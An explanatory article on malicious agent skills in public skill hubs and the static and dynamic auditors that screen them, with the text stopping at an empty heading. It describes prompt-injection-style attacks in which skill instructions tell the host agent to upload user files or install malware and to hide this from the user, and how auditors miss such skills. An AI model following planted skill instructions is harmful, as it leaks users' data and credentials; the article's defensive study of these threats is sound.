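# Automated auditors for agent skills and their limits against adaptive attackers

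## Agent skills and why they are audited before installation

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can read files, run commands and use the network on a person's behalf. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or summarising a spreadsheet. Anyone can write a skill, and other people can find and install it through public sites called skill hubs. Some skills on these hubs steal passwords or give an attacker control of the machine, so several hubs run auditors, programs that inspect a skill and report whether it is safe to install. An auditor may catch nearly every malicious skill in a fixed collection but still miss one whose author revises it until it passes, so a good score on such a collection is weaker evidence of protection than it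 seems.

### What a skill contains and what it can reach

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, date the format to October 2025, when it appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also support it. The format is now an open standard, and Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. An optional, experimental header field lists tools the agent may use without further approval. The instructions follow the header and are written in Markdown, with no restriction on form. The skill's folder can also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files.

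The agent that loads the skill (the host agent) reads it in stages. At startup, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the host agent loads the whole SKILL.md file. It opens the skill's other files only if the task requires them. The author's description therefore largely determines when the skill is used, and an auditor has to check files that many users' agents will never open.

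What an installed skill can do depends on where the agent runs. On a personal computer, Liu and colleagues write, installation typically gives a skill the full privileges of the local user, with little scrutiny and few requests for confirmation. Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can also act through any account the agent has already logged in to. When developers use skills through Anthropic's Messages API, however, the skills run inside a code-execution container, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*. That should keep a bad script away from the user's own machine, though presumably not from the files the user has provided for the task.

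### Two channels of harm

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises CSV files. The skill has an ordinary header, a numbered procedure, and optional scripts and reference documents. The last step of the procedure, presented as validation, is to upload the CSV file to an outside address, so a host agent that completes the procedure sends the user's data to a stranger.

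Yang and colleagues call this the instruction channel, where the harmful part is text that the agent reads and follows. The skill needs no malicious program because the agent can already read a file and send it somewhere. In the other route, the code channel, a bundled script does the damage when it runs. The same CSV skill could leak the same table through its summarising script, even if SKILL.md contained nothing harmful.

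Conventional security tools were built to inspect code. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, examined one malicious skill from ClawHub and concluded that nothing in the skill file was technically malware. The file contained directions for downloading malware from elsewhere, and the harm came from following them.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate vulnerabilities in the skills they confirmed as malicious. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in executable code. A SKILL.md file can also contain ready-to-run shell commands, so the 84.2% can't be treated as the share that works through written instructions to the agent.

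 Counted by technique instead of by file, attacks on the agent's instructions made up 33.1% of the total.

A malicious skill can also combine harmful code with deceptive instructions. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found malicious code in all 76 of the malicious skills they confirmed, and deceptive instructions in 91% of them. By apparent contrast, Liu and colleagues found that skills that download and run remote code rarely also try to override the agent's instructions (8 of 157 did both). Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, since Snyk's category includes any hidden or deceptive instruction, while Liu's covers only attempts to override the user or the system.

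### The hubs

Authors publish skills directly on ClawHub, the public hub for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. SkillsMP and skills.rest mostly index skills from public code repositories, and skills.sh is another large directory. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills at the start of February 2026 to more than 10,700 two weeks later. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from it later in the year and put SkillsMP at over four million skill files.

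Skills are easy to publish. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes ClawHub as open to publishing, with user reports, moderation holds and account bans as safeguards. Liu and colleagues found that neither SkillsMP nor skills.rest enforced central vetting. Bulk publishers use these sites alongside ordinary developers, which matters a good deal when interpreting the statistics.

### ClawHavoc

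In early February 2026, Koi Security (2026), a company that sells protection against malicious add-ons, audited every skill then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

Each skill in the campaign came with professional-looking documentation that falsely said the skill would not work until the reader installed a helper program from another site. This notice could fool a person as easily as an agent. The helper program was malware. On Apple computers, it was Atomic Stealer, a commercially sold program that collects passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. On Windows, it was a trojan that could record keystrokes. The skills posed as things people search for, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, and 29 skills whose names were near-misspellings of "ClawHub".

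Of the six skills outside the campaign, three used a different fake tool. The other three belong to the code channel. Two of them contained working market-search code with a backdoor, and one, a supposed weather tool, read the agent's configuration file and sent the contents away.

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824. One account had published more than 300 malicious skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. ClawHub responded by scanning every published skill with VirusTotal, automatically approving those that seemed harmless, adding a warning label to suspicious ones and blocking the rest.

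Estimates of prevalence (the share of all skills in a hub that are malicious) vary widely. Koi's first count gives 12%, and its second gives about 8%. Snyk's researchers looked at 3,984 ClawHub skills in the same weeks and confirmed only 76 as malicious, or about 2%, but said they had not had time to review everything their tools flagged. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate of roughly 17%. The estimates differ partly because some teams checked more by hand than others.

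Duplicates also inflate some of the counts. The benchmark *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% of which use the fake-prerequisite pattern. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the same 703 and had 193 left. A few prolific campaigns account for most of what researchers have caught, so an auditor that recognises those campaigns will score very well on such data.

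### 157 in 98,380

The most careful early measurement covers two other hubs, skills.rest and SkillsMP. In January 2026 Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from them. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the free text, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and found signs of suspicious behavior, such as the credentials leaving the machine, in 762 cases. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the rest were legitimate tools that do alarming things as part of their normal function, such as password managers and security-testing utilities.

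One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, all of which used a template to impersonate a brand. About 70% of the confirmed skills fetched and ran remote code without trying to override the agent's instructions, and credential theft was especially common in this group. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a separate search that confirmed 131 malicious skills. Credential theft and malicious installers were the most common threats among the 82 that hid their purpose behind a benign cover story.

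Liu and colleagues reasonably treat 157 as a lower bound. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. They rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of this sample to be missed attacks, which would scale up to about 80 more. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that never fired during the test. A dormant trigger does not prove malice, so it is hard to say how many of those belong in the count. They also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

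Yang and colleagues re-examined by hand the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labeled malicious. They upheld 95 as malicious, judged 34 benign, and placed the remaining 28 in between. But the hubs' maintainers removed all 157, which Liu and colleagues offer as outside confirmation of their labels. Removal seems to me weaker evidence than it sounds, because a maintainer who receives a malware report from security researchers loses little by delisting the skill.

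### Malicious, suspicious, risky, benign

Two competent teams can disagree about a third of a dataset because the word "malicious" combines two questions. Yang and colleagues separate intent, which is whether the author designed the skill to compromise its user, from harm, which is whether the skill's behaviour can cause damage regardless of what the author meant.

| Intent | Behaviour can cause harm | No harmful behaviour identified |
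|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

Harm affects a skill's label only when the intent is legitimate, so a failed attempt at theft is still malicious. The CSV skill is malicious with the disguised upload. It would be suspicious if it instead contained a block of scrambled text that nobody could explain, and risky if it openly used an online charting service but was careless about which columns it sent. A version that does its calculations locally and writes a summary is benign.

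Vulnerable skills also count as risky. According to Snyk's report, a vulnerable skill is no threat by itself, but it gives somebody else an opening. For example, if a CSV skill pulls exchange rates from a public web page, anyone able to edit the page could plant instructions there for the agent to read, even though the skill's author only made the mistake of trusting the page. In Snyk's scan, 17.7% of skills on ClawHub took in untrusted outside content, as did 9% of the hundred most used skills on skills.sh, a group in which the scan found no sign of malice.

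Malicious and vulnerable skills also need different remedies. A hub should remove a malicious skill and probably its author too. A vulnerable skill needs a repair, and blocking it takes a useful tool away from people its author never meant to hurt. OpenClaw asks users to report malicious listings to ClawHub but vulnerabilities to the skill's publisher, since ClawHub does not patch other people's code. ClawHub also shows a risk level separately from the audit result. OpenClaw explains that this level reflects how much power a skill has when used as intended, so a legitimate publishing tool can have a medium rating.

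### Who sees what, and where the audit comes in

The author, the hub, the auditor, the user and the host agent all handle a skill before it takes effect, but none of them has complete information about it.

A skill's author knows what it is for. The hub has the package, along with the publishing history, download logs and complaints for the account behind it. An auditor generally has little more than the package. It has no information about the task a user will eventually set or the files and credentials on that user's machine. It also cannot determine what an outside address will serve next month, and a change there can alter the skill's behaviour after release. The auditor uses the package to produce findings, each a suspicious item with a severity, and a verdict on whether to block or allow the whole skill.

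The user sees the hub's listing, which on ClawHub includes the owner, version history, required permissions, download counts and scan status, according to OpenClaw. Download counts are a poor guide because people can inflate them, as Snyk's researchers warn, and several malicious skills had high counts before they were removed. Only the host agent has the skill's text and the user's data available at the same time, and it is also the party most likely to follow that text as instructions. Liu and colleagues observe that a human developer would ignore a line forbidding them to ask the user's permission, but an agent built to follow instructions may obey it.

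Hubs that audit skills do so after the author submits a skill and before the user installs it. The main reason to audit before installation is that a skill runs with the user's own access, so a malicious one can steal a password without having to break in. Removing the skill from the hub later does not undo the theft. Liu and colleagues reported that malicious skills had gone undetected for three months. People cannot check thousands of new packages by hand quickly enough, so some hubs use automated auditors. Yang and colleagues found three auditors each on ClawHub and skills.sh, and none on SkillsMP or skills.rest.

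Even when a skill is audited, the verdict is partly advisory. ClawHub can hold or hide a release, but OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the results as strong signals, not guarantees, and leaves the decision to install with the user. When a scan leads ClawHub to label a version malicious, OpenClaw invites the skill's author to download the stored scan output and fix the listing. This is reasonable for honest developers whose skills were misjudged, but dishonest developers can download the same output.

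## Auditors that read a skill without running it

A static auditor looks for suspicious content in a skill's files and bases its verdict on what it finds, without running any scripts or letting an agent follow the skill's instructions. The four hub auditors that Yang and colleagues tested all work this way. They differ mainly in whether they apply a list of fixed rules, give the text to a language model in a prompt, or use an agent that opens files one at a time and chooses what to read next.

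### Which files the auditor reads

Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* argues that people do not scan a folder of skills as they would a codebase because it does not look like one, even though it can do everything a script can. Cisco's auditor, skill-scanner, takes in SKILL.md and every bundled script and resource, but not every check covers every file. According to the tool's documentation, Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, pattern rules run on all files, while the language model reads only SKILL.md and the scripts. Separate components handle Python code, shell commands and compiled Python. The language model and the deeper Python analysis are off by default, so two scans with the tool can differ considerably in what they check.

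Static auditors cannot read everything in a skill. The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an auditor that two hubs use, lists text inside images and compiled or encrypted content among the things the tool cannot analyse. An auditor's designers have to decide how to treat skills that contain such content. In skill-scanner, a rule reports insufficient coverage as a high-severity finding, which is enough to block the skill. Yang and colleagues object that an incomplete scan is not evidence of malice, and they list this rule among the causes of benign skills being wrongly blocked. But if the auditor lets unread content through, an attacker could hide malicious instructions in it. Sending such skills to a human reviewer is probably better than either option, if the hub has reviewers.

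### Rules, syntax trees and data flow

The simplest check is a pattern rule, which describes text to look for and gives it a name and a severity. Many of SkillSpector's 64 checks, which fall into 16 categories, are pattern rules. Instructions to ignore safety constraints are high severity, as is code that reads login keys or passwords. Sending data to an outside address is medium, and a software dependency without a fixed version is low. Some rules use YARA, a format malware analysts use to describe known malicious files. Another check looks up the skill's dependencies in a public database of known vulnerabilities.

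Pattern rules are fast, and each finding points to the text that triggered it. But a rule matches only the form of that text. Yang and colleagues found that one rule-based auditor, skillscan-security, misclassified an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as code that runs other code.

Syntax-tree analysis avoids some of these mistakes. A parser converts a script into a tree of its parts, such as function calls, assignments and arguments, and the auditor searches the tree instead of the raw text. The auditor then flags calls to a dangerous function but not comments that mention it. SkillSpector rates a call to Python's exec(), which treats any text it receives as code and runs it, as critical. It rates a call that starts another program as high, although plenty of legitimate scripts make such calls.

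In data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, the auditor marks data from a sensitive source, such as a local file or a stored password, and follows it through the script's variables. It reports a finding if the marked data reaches a sensitive destination, such as a network request. SkillSpector rates the severity as critical when passwords flow to the network and high when file contents do. Cisco's tool applies this analysis to Python files and chains of shell commands.

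In the version of the CSV skill where the summarising script leaks the table, the auditor can establish that the script sends the table it reads only by following the data. Reading a file and contacting a web service are both normal operations. A simpler method is to flag the two operations whenever they occur together, as skillscan-security does with access to secrets and network communication. This catches the same leak, but it also flags any skill that reads a password to log in to its own service.

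### How a language model reviews the text

Unlike the rules, a language model can interpret the meaning of a skill's instructions. The skill-scanner tool does this with a single prompt. It combines the skill's contents, omits anything beyond its size limits, and prompts the model to report findings with a threat category, a severity and an explanation.

SkillSpector uses three analysers, each of which inspects every file for particular kinds of attack, including prompt injection (text that tries to redirect the agent) and differences between what a skill declares and what it does. A second pass then checks every finding, whether from a rule or a model, against the relevant file.

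AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, uses an agent to audit a skill in three stages. The agent first explores the package with file-reading and search tools to learn what the project is. It then compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the implementation, and collects evidence for anything malicious or exploitable. Finally, it reviews its own findings, discards those it considers false alarms and merges duplicates. By default, each stage can take up to 80 steps.

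The fifth auditor, skill-vetter, is itself an agent skill. It instructs a coding agent to check where a skill came from, review every file, assess the permissions and assign a risk rating. The instructions list warning signs to look for, but the agent judges for itself whether the permissions fit the skill's purpose. Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter in Claude Code with web access and code execution disabled. Their test skills also lacked author and reputation data, so the agent had little information about where they came from.

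Model review has its own weaknesses. The skill's author is unknown and may have included text meant to manipulate the auditor's model. NVIDIA says its prompt includes protections against such attempts. A model can also give different answers about the same skill on different runs. Cisco offers a setting that runs the model's review several times and keeps the findings that appear in a majority of runs, at a correspondingly higher cost.

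### How findings become a verdict

| Auditor | Publisher | Hub | Method | Condition that Yang and colleagues count as a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | OpenClaw | ClawHub | Rules | Verdict of "malicious" |
| SkillSpector | NVIDIA | ClawHub, skillmd.com | Rules, with optional model review | Recommendation not to install |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | ClawHub | Agent | Safety score of 60 or less |
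| skill-scanner | Cisco | skillmd.com | Rules, with optional model review | Any high or critical finding |
| skill-vetter | An independent author | None | Agent following a skill | Verdict not to install |

The smaller hub skillmd.com also has its own checker, which reports four capabilities of a skill but no severity or verdict. The three auditors on skills.sh come from Snyk, Socket and Gen Digital. They run as closed remote services, so outsiders cannot examine their decision rules. Hubs also change their auditors. In spring 2026, *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described ClawHub's scanning as VirusTotal plus a model-assisted code analyser, and neither appears in the later list by Yang and colleagues.

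ClawHub's engine has the simplest rule. Each match carries a severity and a code, and the engine maps the codes to a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. Yang and colleagues count only "malicious" as a block. They had to reconstruct the engine from its published source code, and their copy reproduced ClawHub's published decisions for all six skills they checked.

Skill-scanner blocks a skill on a single serious finding. It merges the model's findings with those from the rules and keeps the higher severity where they overlap. The model can therefore add a finding or raise its severity but cannot remove one, so turning it on can only increase the number of blocked skills, rightly or wrongly. Yang and colleagues measured the tool in this configuration. Cisco also supplies an optional meta-analyser, a further model pass that can remove probable false positives.

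SkillSpector's second pass can discard findings by default. It keeps those that the model confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6, and the tool then adds up the points for whatever is left. In NVIDIA's published scheme the score is

score = k × (50 × critical + 25 × high + 10 × medium + 5 × low)

where each word stands for the number of findings at that severity, and k is 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts and 1 otherwise. Up to 20 points means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything above 50 means "do not install". The second pass can lower the score of an honest skill that happens to use passwords. It can also rescue a malicious one: Yang and colleagues recorded 109 audits in which the rules alone would have blocked a malicious skill and the model's review let it through.

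AI-Infra-Guard starts from a safety score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding that survives the review. The tool gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues chose a cut-off of 60. One high or critical finding, or two medium ones, will lower a skill's score to that level. A hub could reasonably choose a different cut-off, which would make the auditor look stricter or more lenient without changing how it reads skills.

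With skill-vetter, the agent writes a report that ends in a risk level and a verdict. It doesn't calculate either one, so a different model might weigh the same warning signs differently.

The same findings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose three of these auditors each report one high-severity finding in a skill without scripts. Cisco's tool blocks the skill, and so does AI-Infra-Guard at the cut-off of 60, while SkillSpector gives it 25 points and advises caution. If each auditor instead reports two medium-severity findings, AI-Infra-Guard blocks the skill, Cisco's tool lets it through, and SkillSpector rates it safe at exactly 20 points. Publishers also assign severities differently, so the labels are not strictly comparable. Two auditors that disagree about a skill may therefore have detected the same thing in it.

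Published audit results from ClawHub show how strict a scoring rule can be. Yang and colleagues collected 84,560 SkillSpector reports from ClawHub and found a recommendation not to install in 45.8% of them. SkillSpector gave half the skills at least one finding rated high or above, compared with 28.0% for AI-Infra-Guard. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco estimate that roughly 20% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, which is at the high end of the published figures. Even if that estimate were right and SkillSpector had caught every malicious skill, more than half of its recommendations not to install would be for skills that are not malicious. ClawHub could hardly enforce these recommendations automatically without removing a large part of its catalogue.

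### The CSV skill under three auditors

The CSV skill has two harmful versions, one with the upload written into SKILL.md and one with it in the bundled script.

ClawHub's engine compares each readable file with rules for behaviour such as credential theft and prompt injection. Neither version steals a password or tells the agent to ignore its other instructions. The engine might match the outside address or the network call, but many honest skills contain those too, and it cannot check whether summarising a table requires an upload. It therefore seems unlikely to label either version "malicious", which is consistent with its record of blocking very few skills.

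SkillSpector has more evidence to use. For the script version, data-flow analysis can establish that a file's contents reach the network, a high-severity finding worth 25 points. The outside transmission itself is a medium-severity finding worth 10. The multiplier for scripts raises the total from 35 to 45.5, which means "caution". If the model also reports that the code does something its description omits, this additional medium-severity finding raises the score to 58.5 and changes the recommendation to "do not install".

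The careless version from the previous section, which openly sends data to a charting service, would also score 45.5 points if it used a script to do this. Only the model's comparison of the skill's description with its behaviour distinguishes it from the version that steals data.

For the version with the written upload step, the rules may flag an instruction to transmit data (high) and an outside transmission (medium). Without scripts, the total stays at 35. The user gets a warning, though this version would do the same damage as the one that gets a do-not-install recommendation from SkillSpector.

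These sums use NVIDIA's published points, and the program's actual scores may differ. In the sample report in the same documentation, a skill with a script and two high-severity findings scores 78, but the published points would give it 65.

AI-Infra-Guard can check the whole package against its purpose. In the script version, SKILL.md describes a local summary, but the code contacts an unknown third party. The audit stage is meant to catch this kind of contradiction, and a single high-severity finding would lower the score to the cut-off. The instruction version is harder to catch because the description includes the upload and nothing in the code contradicts it. The agent has to work out that a summary does not need the upload, then keep that finding when it reviews its own results. Yang and colleagues found that in most of this auditor's misses, the agent had identified the harmful part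 of the skill and later dismissed it.

All three auditors lack information about who operates the address and what happens to the table when it arrives, and having it would help a great deal.

### Time and cost

Yang and colleagues also measured how long each audit took and what it would cost at commercial prices. These were their averages per skill for rules alone, the open model Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

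| Auditor | Rules only | With Qwen3.6 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | 0.05 s | – | – |
| SkillSpector | 1.0 s | 160.0 s, $0.003 | 20.5 s, $0.16 |
| skill-scanner | 4.0 s | 69.3 s, $0.0004 | 21.6 s, $0.03 |
| skill-vetter | – | 77.8 s, $0.001 | 69.7 s, $0.51 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 115.9 s, $0.005 | 109.5 s, $0.55 |

The differences come mostly from how often the auditor calls the model and how much text it sends. With GPT-5.4, skill-scanner uses about 8,200 tokens on its single prompt, while AI-Infra-Guard uses about 169,500 as its agent moves through the files. Rules are not always fast, since skillscan-security took 25 seconds without any model. AI-Infra-Guard's times with Qwen3.6 would be longer if Yang and colleagues had not turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, a single audit took more than 1,000 seconds.

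One user can easily spend 55 cents and two minutes on an audit, but a hub has to pay for every skill. Auditing the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would cost about $47,000 using AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, or about $400 with Qwen3.6. If the audits ran one after another, ClawHub's engine would finish in 71 minutes and AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 in 108 days. A hub can run many audits at once, so the money probably matters more than the time. Each new version of a skill also needs a new audit. Auditing the more than four million skill files on SkillsMP using AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 would cost over $2.2 million, although many of those files are likely to be copies.

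Across the twelve combinations of auditor and model, those that used more tokens were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Cheaper designs may therefore be viable, and researchers have tried both sending the model less text and using a smaller model.

### Selecting passages by attention

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* proposes Locate-and-Judge, in which a small model picks out the passages that matter and a larger one reads only those. The method relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier parts of a text as it processes later ones. The hypothesis is that a malicious instruction can succeed only if it captures the attention of the model that reads it. Many harmless instructions will attract attention too, so high attention is a reason to examine a passage more closely, not proof of malice.

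A parser first splits the skill into passages that follow its structure, such as headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, then reads the whole skill together with a request to understand its operational instructions, with no mention of whether the skill is malicious. For each token i of the skill, the method computes Aᵢ, the average attention the token receives from the tokens after the skill text, across the model's last four layers and all their attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention). In the simpler of two scoring schemes, which the researchers used for their large scan, a passage's score is the sum of Aᵢ over its tokens. This favours long passages, other things being equal, because they have more tokens.

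The method sends the five highest-scoring passages, along with a little surrounding text, to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That model estimates how likely each passage is to contain a malicious instruction. The method flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a preset threshold.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, ranking passages by attention put the harmful one in the top five in 86% of cases and in the top ten in 95%. Counting suspicious keywords achieved 86% for both, so attention's only advantage was two more skills at the top-ten cutoff. Keyword counting was clearly better at ranking the harmful passage first, with 48% against 19% for attention.

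The savings are easier to establish. The researchers scanned 134,934 skills from three hubs and sent the larger model an average of 660 tokens per skill, instead of the 1,878 in the full text. They put the cost of the larger model alone at about $34 instead of $76. Token use fell by a factor of 2.8, well short of the "order-of-magnitude" saving in the paper's abstract, though the saving is larger for long skills.

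Of the 131 malicious skills that human reviewers confirmed, the larger model caught 109 when it read only the selected passages and 81 when it read the full text. It may have caught fewer from the full text because long stretches of harmless documentation dilute the evidence. At least one of the two approaches had flagged each of the 131, so the comparison leaves out any skills that both missed. The method's weak point is its first step, in which the parser isolates passages for the small model to rank. Of the 22 skills that only the full reading caught, 13 were missed because the parser did not isolate the harmful passage, so the small model could not rank it properly.

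The hypothesis concerns the attention of the host agent, usually a large commercial model, but the method measures the attention of a far smaller model. The laboratory results suggest that the two overlap but don't show how much. The method also mostly covers the text of SKILL.md, so it would have a fair chance of catching the CSV skill's written upload step, but it isn't designed to find a leak in a bundled script.

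### Auditing with a compact model

Ou and colleagues designed their own auditor, SkillLite, for companies that may not want to send their private skills, which can contain source code and configuration details, to a commercial model. Such a company would need a model small enough to run on its own machines. When small models are given a complete package and asked for a verdict, they rarely flag harmless skills, but they miss many malicious ones.

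SkillLite therefore uses ordinary programs for the search. These fixed analysers extract security-relevant behaviour from all the files, such as access to sensitive files, outside communication, hidden content and attempts to act without the user's approval. The compact model reads SKILL.md and infers the skill's goal and the capabilities it would likely need. For example, a deployment tool may well need network access, but a document formatter probably does not.

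The system then combines each observed behaviour with its surrounding source text and the list of expected capabilities into a report. In a second role, the model assesses whether the skill needs the behaviour, whether the source offers an innocent explanation, and how serious the risk is. Dismissing the most serious attempts to control the agent requires specific evidence that the behaviour is harmless, not just a general appeal to the skill's purpose.

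Ou and colleagues tested the contribution of each part by removing it. The complete system, using the compact model Gemma4:e4b, had a recall of 96.1% on a benchmark called SkillTrustBench. Recall fell to 32.6% without the fixed analysers, 29.2% without the inferred purpose and 61.2% without the surrounding source text. Removing the inferred purpose also eliminated almost all false positives. The compact model apparently rarely flagged behaviour unless it had a purpose to compare it with, although knowing a skill's purpose might seem mainly useful for excusing suspicious behaviour.

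An audit took about 28 seconds on this benchmark, roughly as long as skill-scanner with the same model and a third as long as AI-Infra-Guard. Times from different studies are hard to compare. Ou and colleagues report 0.3 seconds or less for skill-scanner's rules, while Yang and colleagues report 4.0 seconds.

The fixed analysers also limit what SkillLite can find. If they extract nothing from the CSV skill's upload step, the compact model has little to assess, even if it has correctly identified the skill's purpose as summarising tables.

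### Comparing documentation with code, and skills with each other

The auditors described so far examine one skill at a time. Guo and colleagues' SkillProbe also checks for skills that become dangerous in combination. It uses several agents and works in three stages.

In the first stage, existing security tools, with skill-vetter as the baseline, inspect the skill in parallel. If any tool blocks the skill, the block is final.

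The second stage compares the skill's documentation with its code. One agent lists the capabilities that the documentation declares, and another lists those that the code implements. Each capability is a pair of a resource and a type of access, such as "local file, read". The skill passes this check if the two lists match. Otherwise, the documentation declares capabilities that the code doesn't implement, the code implements capabilities that the documentation doesn't declare, or both.

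For the CSV skill with the leaking script, D contains reading a local file, and C contains that plus sending data to the network, so the comparison reveals the undisclosed upload. The comparison is less suited to the version with the written upload step, because the documentation mentions the upload and an extractor could reasonably count it as declared. SkillProbe would then depend on its first stage, or on a judgement about whether the upload makes sense.

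The third stage checks for skills that are dangerous in combination. A skill that looks up customer records might be harmless by itself, and so might one that posts text to a website, but an agent that uses both could publish the records. To avoid testing all 2ᴺ subsets of N skills, SkillProbe tags each skill with the kind of output it produces and the kind of input that would be dangerous for it. Nine rules then define the hazardous pairs. For example, one rule matches sensitive data from one skill with outside network access in another, and a second matches unchecked outside text with a skill that runs commands. The work grows in proportion to the number of skills. SkillProbe's agents must quote the code or documentation that supports each risk they report.

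SkillProbe rejects a skill with a critical problem on any of the three counts, approves one that meets its standards, and labels the rest conditional. These labels vary widely with the model used. When Guo and colleagues audited the 20 most downloaded skills on ClawHub with eight different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 45% conditional and GPT-5.2-Codex labeled 5% conditional. The models' average audit times ranged from 18.5 to 282 seconds per skill.

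SkillProbe then audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills with one of the more lenient models, Nex-N1, and concluded that over 90% failed to meet rigorous standards. That figure includes every skill with any finding, even a minor one. SkillProbe approved 9.9% of the skills with no findings and 59.8% with minor findings, and marked the remaining 30.4% as conditional, so it rejected none.

To study combinations, Guo and colleagues identified 499 skills with at least one risky tag pairing and linked any two that share a type of risk. The resulting 75,373 links connect every skill to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the researchers take this as evidence that the danger is systemic. But with only nine types of risk among 499 skills, a connected network is close to inevitable. SkillProbe also never ran the skills together, so a link does not show that an agent would pass one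 skill's output to the other, or that harm would follow if it did.

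## Auditors that run a skill and watch what it does

A dynamic auditor installs a skill in an isolated environment, gives an agent a task that calls for the skill, and records the effects on files, programs and network connections. It can observe effects that a static auditor has to predict from the skill's files, but only for the tasks it tries and the conditions it sets up.

### Why effects are harder to disguise than text

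An attacker could word the CSV skill's upload step in many ways, or move it from SKILL.md to the script, and each version would give a static auditor different text to judge. But to steal the table, every version has to send it off the machine. Every file access and outgoing connection passes through the operating system, where an auditor can record it no matter how the instructions describe it.

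When an auditor observes an effect, it still has to establish whether the skill caused it and whether the user's task called for it. Agents open files and contact websites during ordinary work, with or without a skill. And a skill that openly sends a table to a charting service makes much the same network request as one that steals the table.

The effect also has to happen during the audit, and it may require a particular file, password or request to trigger it. Most of the unconfirmed skills that Liu and colleagues rechecked had triggers that never fired during the short runs.

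### SkillSentry: the same task with and without the skill

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a controlled experiment. The auditor first uses the skill's description, the user's inputs and the deployer's policy to draw up a "capability contract", which lists the resources, operations, destinations and output that the task needs. A skill can't widen its contract by requesting more permissions. For a skill that formats documents, the contract would cover reading the chosen document and writing a formatted copy, but not network access.

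SkillSentry then reads the whole package for behaviour that might exceed the contract, and writes a test plan for each case it finds. The plan lists a possible trigger, the expected action, why that action may exceed the contract, and what evidence would show that it had completed. A language model acting as a critic discards any plan that the package's contents do not support. Up to this point SkillSentry works like a static auditor, except that it uses its findings only to decide what to test.

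Suppose the formatter's package includes a script that looks for a file of stored passwords and sends it to an outside address. SkillSentry builds two test environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs, in this case the document. The decoy, which Li and colleagues call a honey world, adds only the minimum the test plan requires, in this case a fake password file with a unique mark. The agent performs the formatting task in each environment with and without the skill, always from the matching starting state and with the same budget.

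| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The agent reads the document and writes a formatted copy | The same, and the script finds no password file |
| Decoy | The agent reads the document and writes a formatted copy | The same, and the script reads the fake passwords and sends them out |

SkillSentry compares the two runs in each row and removes the effects they share. This leaves nothing suspicious in the ordinary environment, but in the decoy environment it leaves the script reading the password file and sending it. If the agent had also opened the file in the run without the skill, SkillSentry would not have attributed opening it to the skill.

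A verifier then checks whether the remaining effect completed and whether something in the package explains it. An agent's statement that it sent a file is not enough, and neither is a failed command. For less clear-cut findings, another review checks whether the task might have needed the effect. This review can clear a skill but cannot add an accusation. For the formatter, the verdict is "unsafe" because the fake passwords were sent out, the script explains how, and formatting a document doesn't require sending them.

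If the script had run to the end and touched only the document, the verdict would have been "no verified violation", provided every other required test also completed. If the agent had declined to run the script, or the run had stopped before reaching it, the verdict would have been "unresolved". A hub that allowed every skill without an unsafe verdict would let untested skills through along with the tested ones.

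Requiring completed effects fits poorly with Yang and colleagues' definition of malicious, which includes failed thefts. SkillSentry can also label a skill malicious when its author may have meant no harm. In one case study by Li and colleagues, a skill was described as asking before it deleted temporary files, but its cleanup script deleted them without asking. In another, a supposedly read-only dashboard made a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine. SkillSentry marked both malicious, but either could be the work of a careless author, in which case Yang and colleagues would call the skill risky.

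### SkillSentry's results

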